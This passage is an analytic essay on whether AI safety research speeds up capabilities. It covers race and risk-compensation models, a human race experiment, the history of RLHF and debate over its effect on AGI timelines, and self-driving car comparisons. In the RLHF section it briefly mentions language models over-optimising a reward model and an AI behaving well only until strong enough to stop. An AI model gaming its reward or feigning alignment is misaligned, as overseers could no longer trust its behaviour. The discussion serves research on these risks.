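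The model assumes a single, irreversible catastrophe, so developers cannot learn from accidents. If an overconfident developer had a serious accident that people survived, it would probably lower its estimate of S and reduce C. The model also leaves out regulators, who could limit C when a developer wanted to raise it, though news of alignment progress might persuade them to relax the limit.

In the model, the developer also does no safety work of its own. Trammell noted that if it did, outside safety work could lead it to do less, which economists call crowding out. He left this effect out to study the increase in capability alone, so the model may understate how much of a safety improvement a developer can cancel.

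The developer in the model knows the risk, so its only reason to take more is that the gamble has become more attractive. A reader doubted that this describes AI well. The reader thought that people who build AI and people who work on its safety want similar things, and mostly disagree about how dangerous AI is. Trammell thought that their preferences did differ, but accepted that disagreement about the facts could matter more. If it does, the gap between perceived and actual safety matters more than k, and better evidence about the risk could change a developer's choice a great deal.

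The model also leaves out time. A higher C means a more capable or more widely used AI, but Trammell does not say when that AI arrives, so the model can't be used to work out whether AGI comes sooner.

### What rivals change

A developer in a race may take extra risk both to avoid losing and to gain more from its own AI. Robert Trager and four co-authors studied this two years before Trammell's post. In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova et al., 2022), they asked whether breakthroughs in AI safety always lead to safer AI systems. Modeling Cooperation, a group that helped turn their model into an interactive tool, described a case in which everyone learns to align many AI systems cheaply, yet the systems companies deploy a few years later are as risky as before, because each company has used the breakthrough to build a more powerful system and stay ahead of the others.

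In this model too, safety improvements always reduce risk when companies are operating at a "performance boundary", beyond which better performance is prohibitively expensive. Companies well short of that boundary may completely offset a small improvement, and only a large one is sure to help. So safety research may be most useful where companies care least about safety, because they have no caution left to give up. Modeling Cooperation noted that this conclusion assumes the research doesn't move the boundary. A method that made better performance affordable (a technique effect) would bring back some of the risk.

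Trager's group and Trammell disagree about how often safety work raises the total risk. Trammell thought it typical when a developer is far below its limit and prefers life without risky AI to a catastrophe. Modeling Cooperation called it highly unlikely in practice, because it requires a particular rule for who wins the race and a safety improvement that works equally well at every level of performance. Trammell makes a similar assumption in the survival formula, where doubling S allows twice the capability at every level of risk. Many alignment methods probably don't meet this condition. If a method works on today's models but fails on much more capable ones, it gives developers who know this little reason to build the more capable models, though developers who don't know might build them anyway.

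The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* adds dates and has three laboratories race through Gan's 18-month scenario. Each wants to arrive early because a one-year lead over a rival multiplies its odds of winning a commercial prize against that rival by 2.5. Each also bears only part of the danger it creates. At full speed, the race has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

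If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the laboratories kept to their old pace, that probability would fall to 63 percent. In the model, they instead raise the share of computing power for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the probability falls only to 66 percent. For this and larger improvements in the model, this shift cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. By the paper's formula for arrival dates, the higher capability share shortens the race from 18 months to about 17.

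Gan compares this with a common rule that sets the same research share for all three laboratories. The best share for them jointly is only 0.06 percent, which stretches the period to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 5.8 percent. When safety research becomes more productive, the best common share rises to 0.22 percent. The same formula then gives a period of about 58 months, so the final AI arrives roughly 11 months sooner, compared with one month sooner in the race. This supports Trammell's point that cautious developers have more room to speed up. But an earlier date does not have to mean more danger, since the chance of catastrophe still falls to 4.9 percent.

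These results depend on invented inputs. The 18 months and the 75 percent both come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. Extra speed requires disproportionately more computing power, which is probably one reason racing cancels only part of the improvement.

Rivals may even respond to safety progress by slowing down together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms and a safety threshold that rises steadily. A disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm's AI is above the threshold. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", staying level with the threshold. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed, and let d be how fast both firms' profits grow when they advance together at full speed. Pacing is then worth at least as much to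 the two firms as racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g) · d

where λ is a measure of the danger from racing. If d is 5 percent a year and safety advances at a fifth of full speed, the danger has to be at least 4 percent a year. If safety advances at four fifths of full speed, 1 percent is enough. The firms give up less profit by waiting for safety when safety moves quickly.

The inequality alone doesn't guarantee that both firms will pace, because one might still break away from the other. Fudenberg and Koh found that racing can remain an equilibrium (where neither firm gains by changing course alone) even when safety advances almost at full speed. Pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices.

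Firms that pace move exactly as fast as the safety threshold rises, so they bring AGI closer in proportion to safety progress. Fudenberg and Koh count this as safe because, in their model, everyone can see the threshold and it accounts for every danger. Wei Dai worries that real developers would see only part of what determines the threshold. If news of alignment progress convinced them that the threshold was higher than it was, two firms could keep level with the apparent threshold while exceeding the real one.

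Competition can also make companies ignore danger altogether. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Because these firms already race despite the expected loss, they need little reassurance about safety.

### The safety tax

Developers in a race can also respond to good news by spending less on safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers who divide computing power between performance and safety. If a developer spends X_p on performance and X_s on safety, its performance p and safety s are

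p = B · (X_p)^β

s = A · (X_s)^α · p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer's spending is, and α and β measure how well safety and performance scale with computing power. The chance that the developer avoids causing a disaster is s/(1 + s), so s is the odds of a safe outcome. θ represents the safety tax, the extra cost of keeping a system safe as it becomes more powerful.

Suppose α and β are both one half, the odds of safety are 4 to 1, and a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise to about 4.8 to 1, because the extra safety work outweighs the extra danger. If θ is 2, they fall to about 2.8 to 1. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ is small or even negative where customers insist on safety, as buyers of self-driving cars probably do.

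An alignment method that lowers θ or raises A reduces the computing power needed for a given level of safety. News about the method can change what developers believe about A even if A itself stays the same. If exaggerated publicity leads a developer to overestimate A, it could move computing power from safety to performance because it expects to need less for the same level of safety. This would be a reassurance effect even though the developer had not decided to accept more risk.

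### An experiment with an artificial race

People in a race may not behave as the models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) tested how people respond to different levels of danger. Participants recruited online played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward by 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more points in the round. Two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one player chose unsafe development, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6.

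The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. If the maximum was 60 percent, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30 percent chance.

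Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general attitude to risk would influence their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers later added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent. The analysis covered 338 people and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The last column of the table below multiplies the maximum risk by the average share of unsafe choices.

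| Maximum risk | Players | Share of unsafe choices | Approximate risk for a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 6% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 33% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 51% |

Players chose unsafe development somewhat more often when the maximum risk was 10 percent, as risk compensation predicts, but this cancelled very little of the reduction in risk. A winner's risk was 6.4 percent in the 10 percent group and 33 percent in the 60 percent group. If the 10 percent group had made unsafe choices as often as the 60 percent group, its figure would have been 5.6 percent, so the extra unsafe choices cancelled about 3 percent of the reduction. The game left little room for more compensation, since players already chose unsafe development more than half the time and could not go faster than 1.5 steps.

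This small difference was barely statistically significant in a simple comparison, and not significant after adjusting for other influences. It may also have another cause. Fernández Domingos and Han tested the 10 percent group later than the others, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group.

Players paid more attention to their rivals. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one. In the kind of analysis planned beforehand, the effect was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development, as the paper's title claims, is less clear. When both players had just chosen safe development, players who were ahead were less likely to choose unsafe development, but this tendency disappeared if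 they had just chosen unsafe development themselves.

These patterns suggest that the effect of alignment news could spread through a race even if the news reassured only one company. If that company sped up, its rivals might speed up too, to keep up, whatever they thought of the news. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because the players knew the exact risk and received no news about safety, and a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk.

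### When only cautious laboratories adopt safety work

In all of these models, safety work lets developers go faster. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, argues that safety work slows some developers down, and that this slowdown is the problem ("P(doom)" means the probability of an AI catastrophe).

Suppose researchers show that AI systems need more safeguards, but no law requires them. Cautious laboratories add the safeguards, spend computing power on tests and retrain models that fail. Reckless laboratories ignore the findings and pull ahead. Their better models attract more investment and help them build the next generation, so the lead grows. Eventually the most advanced laboratory is one that cares little about safety, and the post argues that this leaves everyone in more danger than if researchers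 had found less. It recommends spending much more on advocacy and policy, so that every laboratory has to meet the same standards.

The post says that perhaps its weakest premise is that caution slows a laboratory down. It acknowledges that the leading laboratories have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety, but predicts that this will change. Safety work can also help a company compete if customers want reliable products. In Jensen and colleagues' terms, the argument holds only if θ is high. A cheap alignment method that also improves the product would appeal to a reckless laboratory as much as to a cautious one.

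The other laboratories might not race ahead either. In Gan's model, when one of three laboratories adopts the slow pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow down part of the way, though this achieves much less than a common rule would. Whether rivals slow down at all depends on how large the prize for winning is compared with what each company would earn anyway. With a smaller prize, they can respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up, which is the outcome feared in the post.

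Someone who accepts the post's argument might want to help cautious laboratories keep up, for example with cheaper computing power. Jensen and colleagues found that helping a developer only somewhat more cautious than its rival often made a disaster more likely, because the rival responded by taking less care over safety. Helping a much more cautious developer usually made a disaster less likely, provided that only the winner of the race could cause one. They tested these claims on many sets of parameter values but did not prove them.

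The post is mainly about research that reveals a need for costly safeguards, while the worry about reassurance is about news that a problem has been solved. The same laboratory could slow down when a test exposes a danger and speed up when a method removes it. News of a solution would help a cautious laboratory catch up if the unsolved problem had made it fall behind. AGI might then come somewhat sooner, but from a developer more likely to stop when it finds the next problem.

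## How RLHF went from alignment research to product

People on both sides of the argument cite RLHF more than any other case. Alignment researchers developed it to make AI systems do what people want, and OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, some of those researchers were arguing over whether the method had brought AGI closer.

### How the method works

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. After that it can continue a document, but it often won't do what a user asks. If someone types an exam question, it may respond with another exam question, because exam papers usually continue that way. RLHF, as developers apply it to chatbots, changes this in three steps:

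1. People write good answers to sample requests, and developers train the model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many further requests, and people rank them. Developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to earn higher scores.

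If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 50 percent. If A scores one point higher, it is 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions match people's rankings as closely as possible. The reward model can then judge far more answers than people could read.

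The reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgment, and a language model trained too hard to maximise its scores learns to produce answers that score higher than they should. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts too far from the version that came out of the first step. The penalty does not correct mistakes that people make when they rank answers.

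### Why alignment researchers developed it

Paul Christiano later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021). In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) wrote that since 2015 he had thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate its actions and train it to produce the ones they rated highly. He expected this to run into trouble with more capable systems, because people can't easily judge the consequences of a complicated action and an AI might behave well only until it was strong enough to stop doing so.

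He wanted to work on remedies for these problems. One was debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Another was to have AI assistants help people break a hard question into easier ones. But most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had no interest in what might go wrong afterwards. He worked on RLHF partly to show them that the basic method was feasible.

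When Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017, he considered using feedback from a computer program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that human feedback would be more convincing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues reported that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

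An attempt that year to apply the method to language models did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind. A follow-up paper improved the method enough that it seemed ready for production, and some of the team, under Ryan Lowe, began applying it to OpenAI's products.

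### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

Lowe's group described the result in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and called the trained versions InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers. The group used about 13,000 requests for the imitation step, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step, many of them from OpenAI's customers. In the ranking step, a contractor ranked four to nine answers per request. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so the reward model learned from many more comparisons than requests.

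Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85 percent of the time, though both models have 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). When GPT-3 was given a careful prompt with examples of good answers, raters still preferred InstructGPT 71 percent of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. The final training step for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2 percent as much computing power as training GPT-3.

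The raters judged how well each answer met requests of the kind customers sent, and the small model was much better at trying to do what customers asked. The raters' preference for it doesn't mean that it knew more or reasoned better. RLHF made models slightly worse on some standard tests of language ability until the group mixed some of the original training back in. Part of the improvement came from imitation, since models trained only on the contractors' written answers also beat GPT-3.

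OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default for its paying developers in January 2022. On 30 November it released ChatGPT, which anyone could use free in a web browser. OpenAI had trained it on conversations, using a method similar to InstructGPT's and starting from a newer model in the GPT-3.5 series. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

### Christiano's defence

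Christiano published his defence on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT came out. He argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and companies could fix many obvious problems with cruder methods. He also argued that as models improved, RLHF would become more valuable, but others would become more certain to develop it.

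In a footnote added much later, Christiano "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 made him one of the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not one of the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These last two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

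He believed the benefits were larger. Researchers who want to study how RLHF fails need a system trained with RLHF, and other people are unlikely to care about a speculative failure while models still fail in plenty of ordinary ways. Debate and similar proposals reuse RLHF's technical parts. Building a simple method also teaches researchers how to put an idea into practice. A field that avoided everything useful to companies might be unable to build its own solutions when it needed them.

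The defence depends on the work that followed, and Christiano conceded in the comments that most follow-up work on RLHF had not worked well with models as large as GPT-3. He had expected debate and related methods to show interesting results with much smaller models, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. Alignment researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied approaches better suited to small models. He said this was the most compelling argument against the value of his work.

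### How much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was the main critic in the comments. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that its effect equalled about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He also doubted that others would have developed the method soon, because GPT-3 had been available for well over a year and only OpenAI and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, had built the systems needed for RLHF.

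Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT was the first version most people could easily talk to. It revealed progress that the public had missed, but he thought people would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He expected that a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have been received in much the same way. He named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, as someone else who would have done "this or something else equally good". Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from the work if someone had warned him.

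Two OpenAI models from 2022 offer a partial test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that human reviewers had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 against a reward model. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one commenter who had used the models on most days for a year found the change from the original GPT-3 to 002 much clearer than the change from 002 to 003. Another found 002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT obviously better. The comparison favours Christiano somewhat, but it tests only the final step of RLHF. Because 002 had also learned from human ratings, the comparison can't show how a product would have done without them.

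In February 2023, Habryka also cited the threatening behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence that the alternatives to RLHF were commercially useless. He was relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained the chatbot without RLHF. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. A third suggested that RLHF makes only a modest difference to the quality of a model's best answers, but a larger one to how often it gives terrible answers. A company worried about its reputation may care more about the terrible answers when deciding whether to release a product.

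Habryka and Christiano ended up closer to agreement than they began. Habryka was comparing $10 billion with total AI investment of $200–500 billion in 2023, and Christiano accepted an increase of 2–5 percent on that definition. Christiano estimated that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment and saw a small chance that the race between companies would matter much more.

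These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF responsible for at least 4 to 8 weeks. Even that assumes nobody else would have supplied a substitute.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's defence undermined itself, because if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work did no harm but also no good. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner. That is a fair reply, but it applies to the harm as well, because if his work gave alignment researchers an early start, it probably gave product teams one too.

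### The overhang argument

Christiano also thought that developing a useful technique earlier speeds up AGI by less than it seems to. If researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer. Once someone noticed this unused potential, a kind of overhang, progress would have been faster and more abrupt, so some of the time gained by avoiding RLHF would have been lost later.

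*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, criticised this argument three weeks later. It argued that there is no clear line between using up an overhang and discovering new capabilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets better answers by asking a model to write out its reasoning. According to Conjecture, a small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew the trick for years before it became widely known, and companies only began training models to use it after that. A critic replied that the trick had spread when models became good enough to benefit from it, so almost nothing was lost through the delay.

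Conjecture also warned that a small gain early in an exponential process has a large effect later. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that this is wrong for the date of AGI. If capability C grows at a rate proportional to itself,

dC/dt = kC,

then a discovery that raises C by a fraction j brings every later level forward by

ln(1 + j) / k

The formula doesn't include the date of the discovery, so if capability doubles every year, a 10 percent gain saves about seven weeks whether it comes ten years or one year before AGI. Conjecture's graph showed a large effect only because its "slight increase" was a jump equivalent to a third to a half of the remaining time.

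Another reader thought Conjecture's claim might hold if growth were faster than exponential. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to C², so that capability would in theory become infinite on a particular date. A 10 percent gain then removes about 9 percent of the remaining time, which is 11 months if ten years remain and one month if one year remains, so early discoveries would matter more. Nobody in the exchange had evidence about which kind of growth applies to AI.

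One commenter quantified the overhang argument, calling it "very plausible" that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring AGI forward by only half a year. The commenter reasoned that chip development, investment, training people and building products all take time, and that impressive AI speeds them up only partly. The commenter was almost certainly Christiano, because the reply restates in the first person the argument that Conjecture had quoted from him.

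Suppose AGI would otherwise arrive at the start of 2033, and a discovery at the start of 2023 gives people the AI they would have had at the start of 2024. By this guess, AGI then arrives in mid-2032. People have 9.5 years before AGI instead of 10, but they spend all 9.5 with AI at or above the 2024 level, compared with 9 without the discovery. AGI still arrives six months sooner, so the overhang doesn't cancel the acceleration.

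Whether getting stronger systems sooner is worthwhile depends on how much more researchers can achieve in a year with them. If these systems arrive a year sooner and this brings AGI forward by s years, researchers lose a year with weaker systems and gain 1 − s years with stronger ones. A year with the stronger systems therefore has to be worth at least 1/(1 − s) times as much as a year with the weaker ones.

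| AGI brought forward by | Later time gained | Later time must be worth at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 years | 0.75 years | 1.3 times as much |
| 0.5 years | 0.5 years | 2 times as much |
| 0.8 years | 0.2 years | 5 times as much |
| 1 year | None | No value is enough |

Under the half-year guess, the reply calculated that later time would have to be worth twice as much as the lost year to break even. It also claimed that most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done close to a catastrophe, though the average gap might be smaller. If later time were worth ten times as much, half a year of it would more than make up for the lost year. Yet the writer believed that faster progress had probably become harmful overall around the time of GPT-3, and was less harmful in 2023 than people would guess. Conjecture agreed, except that it put the change at about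 GPT-2, so the two sides disagreed mainly about the size of the harm.

The half-year figure may be too low. Conjecture argued that large general language models were not an inevitable path for AI, so without the early successes the field might have taken another path and never made up the lost progress. A commenter from AI Impacts had looked at past advances in AI and other technologies and found no sign that a large advance slowed later progress, which would put the figure near a full year, though the data were limited and the analysis preliminary. Another reader noted that closing an overhang early is clearly good only if impressive demonstrations don't attract new money, and Christiano and Habryka both said that ChatGPT did.

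RLHF may be one of the better cases for the argument, because it is a fairly obvious idea that a company could adopt quickly once it wanted to. A delay in inventing it would have been easier to make up than a delay in building chip factories.

### What the case shows

This history is strong evidence that RLHF, as a technique, affected products. OpenAI's raters preferred a small aligned model to a much larger unaligned one, and customers got a system that followed instructions. Andrew Critch described this kind of effect, and a few dozen people at one company did most of the work that produced it here.

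The evidence about AGI's date is much weaker. The estimates run from a few days to 16 weeks, they measure different things, and all are guesses by people who had taken a side. They also depend heavily on judgment. For example, a commenter on Conjecture's post compared the harm from speeding up capabilities with the value of safety work by multiplying three numbers: safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers (1 to 10 percent), how much they advance capabilities compared with people who try to (10 percent), and the harm of a month of faster capabilities relative to the benefit of a month of faster safety research (10 times). The harm came to 1–10 percent of the benefit, but it rises to 10–100 percent if safety researchers advance capabilities as much as everyone else does. Someone who thinks RLHF was typical of alignment research will choose a much higher second number than someone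 who thinks it was an exception.

The RLHF case provides little evidence about the reassurance effect. Companies adopted RLHF because it made their models work better, and there is no sign that they did so because they thought AGI had become safer. It may have reassured them that a chatbot would not insult customers, but they could check that risk to their reputation by testing the product. Christiano considered the objection that RLHF gives people a false sense of security by hiding problems. He replied that companies would otherwise hide the same problems with cruder methods, and that it was too optimistic to expect superficial failures to force anyone to find deep solutions. If he is right, describing RLHF more modestly would have changed very little.

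In 2026 preference training is a routine stage in building a chatbot. Developers use it to shape a model's tone, helpfulness and refusals, and they often have AI models make some of the comparisons. For mathematics and programming they rely heavily on reinforcement learning with automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. DeepSeek used both methods to train R1, released in January 2025, with automatic checks for reasoning and preference-trained reward models for general helpfulness and harmlessness. Since the leading companies all use some form of preference training already, improving it would probably change their products less than RLHF did in 2022.

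## Self-driving cars and other analogies

People on both sides of the argument compare AI with self-driving cars. Some say that doubts about safety keep these cars off the road, so convincing evidence of safety would bring them sooner, and news of alignment progress would do the same for AGI. Others say that a car that can't drive safely doesn't work yet, so safety is part of building the car and nobody would think of hiding progress on it.

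### How each side uses the comparison

Rose (2019), in *Confused about AI research as a means of addressing AI risk*, asked how OpenAI's plan to build an aligned AGI allowed for competition. By analogy, a company that made much safer cars would achieve nothing if few people bought them. Paul Christiano, who was then at OpenAI, replied on 17 March 2019 that buyers care somewhat about safety and that legislators may regulate it. The few leading developers might also all pay for safety if it was cheap enough and the moral case clear. But if nobody had any idea how to build a safe car, he wrote, "there is no way that anyone is going to use a safe car", however much people cared.

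Christiano meant that demand for safety achieves nothing until someone knows how to supply it, not that people would refuse to ride in an unsafe car. He wanted research to reduce the burden of safety enough that developers would adopt it with only mild regulation or cooperation. His remark gives no reason to think that a safe design would bring cars to market earlier.

The claim that safety concerns delay self-driving cars has a different basis. Most of the cars' value comes from doing without a driver, and a company can't do that until the car copes with unusual events, such as an object it doesn't recognise on a snowy road. Leopold Aschenbrenner's race argument has the same form, though his example was a dangerous drug. Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case, because nobody would stockpile bombs that went off at random. The mechanisms that control detonation therefore helped make nuclear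 arsenals possible.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, prefers to compare AI with aircraft. Interviewed for TIME's *Yann LeCun* while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that nobody in 1960 would have put a thousand people in the first transatlantic jet without testing it. Airliners became very safe through decades of careful engineering, and he expected AI to do the same. TIME added an editor's note that thousands of passengers had died during that process.

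Decker argues in *AI Alignment is the Default* that engineers will treat AI as they would treat flying saucers. Nobody is working out how to stop flying saucers from crashing, but if someone invents them, engineers will test them and patch particular problems. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that future systems will probably be, to a significant extent, scaled-up versions of current ones, which is a reason to expect this approach to carry over to AGI. On this view there is little point in hiding progress, because safety improves only when engineers build systems, watch them fail and share what they learn.

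These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different effects. If safety is part of making a car work, better safety brings the car sooner whether or not anyone announces it, which is a technique effect. The claim that doubts about safety delay the cars is about the reassurance effect.

### Uber and Cruise

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The employee behind the wheel, whose job was to intervene, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators later found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

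Uber stopped all its road tests, and eight days after the death Arizona's governor withdrew the company's permission to test there. Uber resumed road tests in Pittsburgh that December, with two employees in each car and strict limits on speed and weather. The death therefore halted Uber's road testing for about nine months. Investors still put another $1 billion into the self-driving unit in April 2019, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. Uber handed the unit to a rival, Aurora, in December 2020, while trying to cut its losses during the pandemic.

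Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had a worse setback. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, to charge for driverless rides at all hours throughout San Francisco. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise did not tell officials clearly about the dragging. On 24 October California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

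Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road across the United States, lost its chief executive, and laid off about a quarter of its staff. It resumed driving in 2024 with people behind the wheel. That December, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It said expanding the service would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market.

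Both cases show that bad news about safety can stop deployment quickly when a regulator controls the permits. They are weaker evidence that good news speeds it up. Each company lost its permission because officials had lost confidence in that company, not because of a general doubt about driverless cars that a research result could have removed. Waymo kept driving in San Francisco while Cruise was suspended, and in March 2024 California let Waymo extend its paid service to Los Angeles.

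Carmakers also sold self-driving technology without proving that it could replace a driver, by marketing it as driver assistance and leaving the person in the driver's seat responsible. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* links automotive AI in the United States to at least 25 confirmed deaths, and says most of the vehicles that use it offer assistance rather than full self-driving. Its author had urged the government to act, but neither the warnings nor an early death led it to do so. This history is evidence against the claim that a product can't reach the market until it is safe. AI companies can do much the same by releasing an unreliable agent and telling customers to check its work.

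### Waymo's safety record and its growth

Waymo has published the most detailed evidence that driverless cars are safe. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, analysed 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven without anyone behind the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. They compared the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers on non-freeway streets in the same areas, adjusting the human rates to reflect where within each area Waymo's cars drove.

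| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 82% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at an intersection | 96% |

These differences are large, and only a severe bias could produce them all. But Waymo chooses the streets its cars use, and remote staff can advise the cars in unclear situations. The figures therefore apply to a service in selected places with human support, and a car that could drive anywhere by itself might do worse.

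The data also say little about deaths. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, discusses a 2016 paper on how many miles a test would need. If a fleet causes deaths at a rate of r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without causing any is

exp(−rn)

The average American rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a fleet is no worse than this, its cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet as dangerous as the average human driver would have a 5 percent chance of causing no deaths over that distance, and a 54 percent chance over 56.7 million miles. Injuries are much more common, so researchers could draw conclusions about them sooner.

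The next table sets Waymo's growth beside the evidence it published.

| Date | Service | Safety evidence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Waymo opens driverless rides to the public in suburbs of Phoenix | Three weeks later, a report on 6.1 million miles, nearly all with a safety driver |
| August 2023 | California allows paid driverless rides at all hours across San Francisco | |
| December 2023 | | A comparison over 7.1 million driverless miles finds 85% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers |
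| May–June 2024 | 50,000 paid rides a week; San Francisco service opens to everyone | |
| April–May 2025 | 250,000 paid rides a week | The 56.7-million-mile comparison |
| February 2026 | About 400,000 rides a week | |

If published evidence of safety had allowed Waymo to grow, the evidence should have come before the growth. It did in San Francisco, where the service opened to everyone six months after the December 2023 comparison. But Waymo opened in Phoenix before it published its first large report, and California granted the 2023 permission before the first large comparison of injury crashes. Weekly rides grew fivefold in the year before the 56.7-million-mile study and by about 60 percent in the nine months after it.

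The safety evidence also depended on the growth, because Waymo could not have compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving until its cars had driven them. Better software probably helped to lower the crash rate and also helped Waymo expand by letting its cars handle more streets. Waymo also raised $5.6 billion in October 2024 and $16 billion in February 2026. Because technology, permits and funding all changed together, the order of events can't establish how much the published results contributed to the growth. Publishing the results may have helped to persuade investors and city officials, but Waymo could also have shown them the results privately.

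Other reactions suggest that safety data resolve fewer objections than engineers might hope. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, but it kept its service running. In February 2026 New York's governor dropped a plan to allow driverless taxis outside New York City because it lacked support in the legislature. Taxi drivers and their unions worry about jobs, which a lower crash rate would not protect. Governments could resist AGI for similar reasons, which good news about alignment would not remove.

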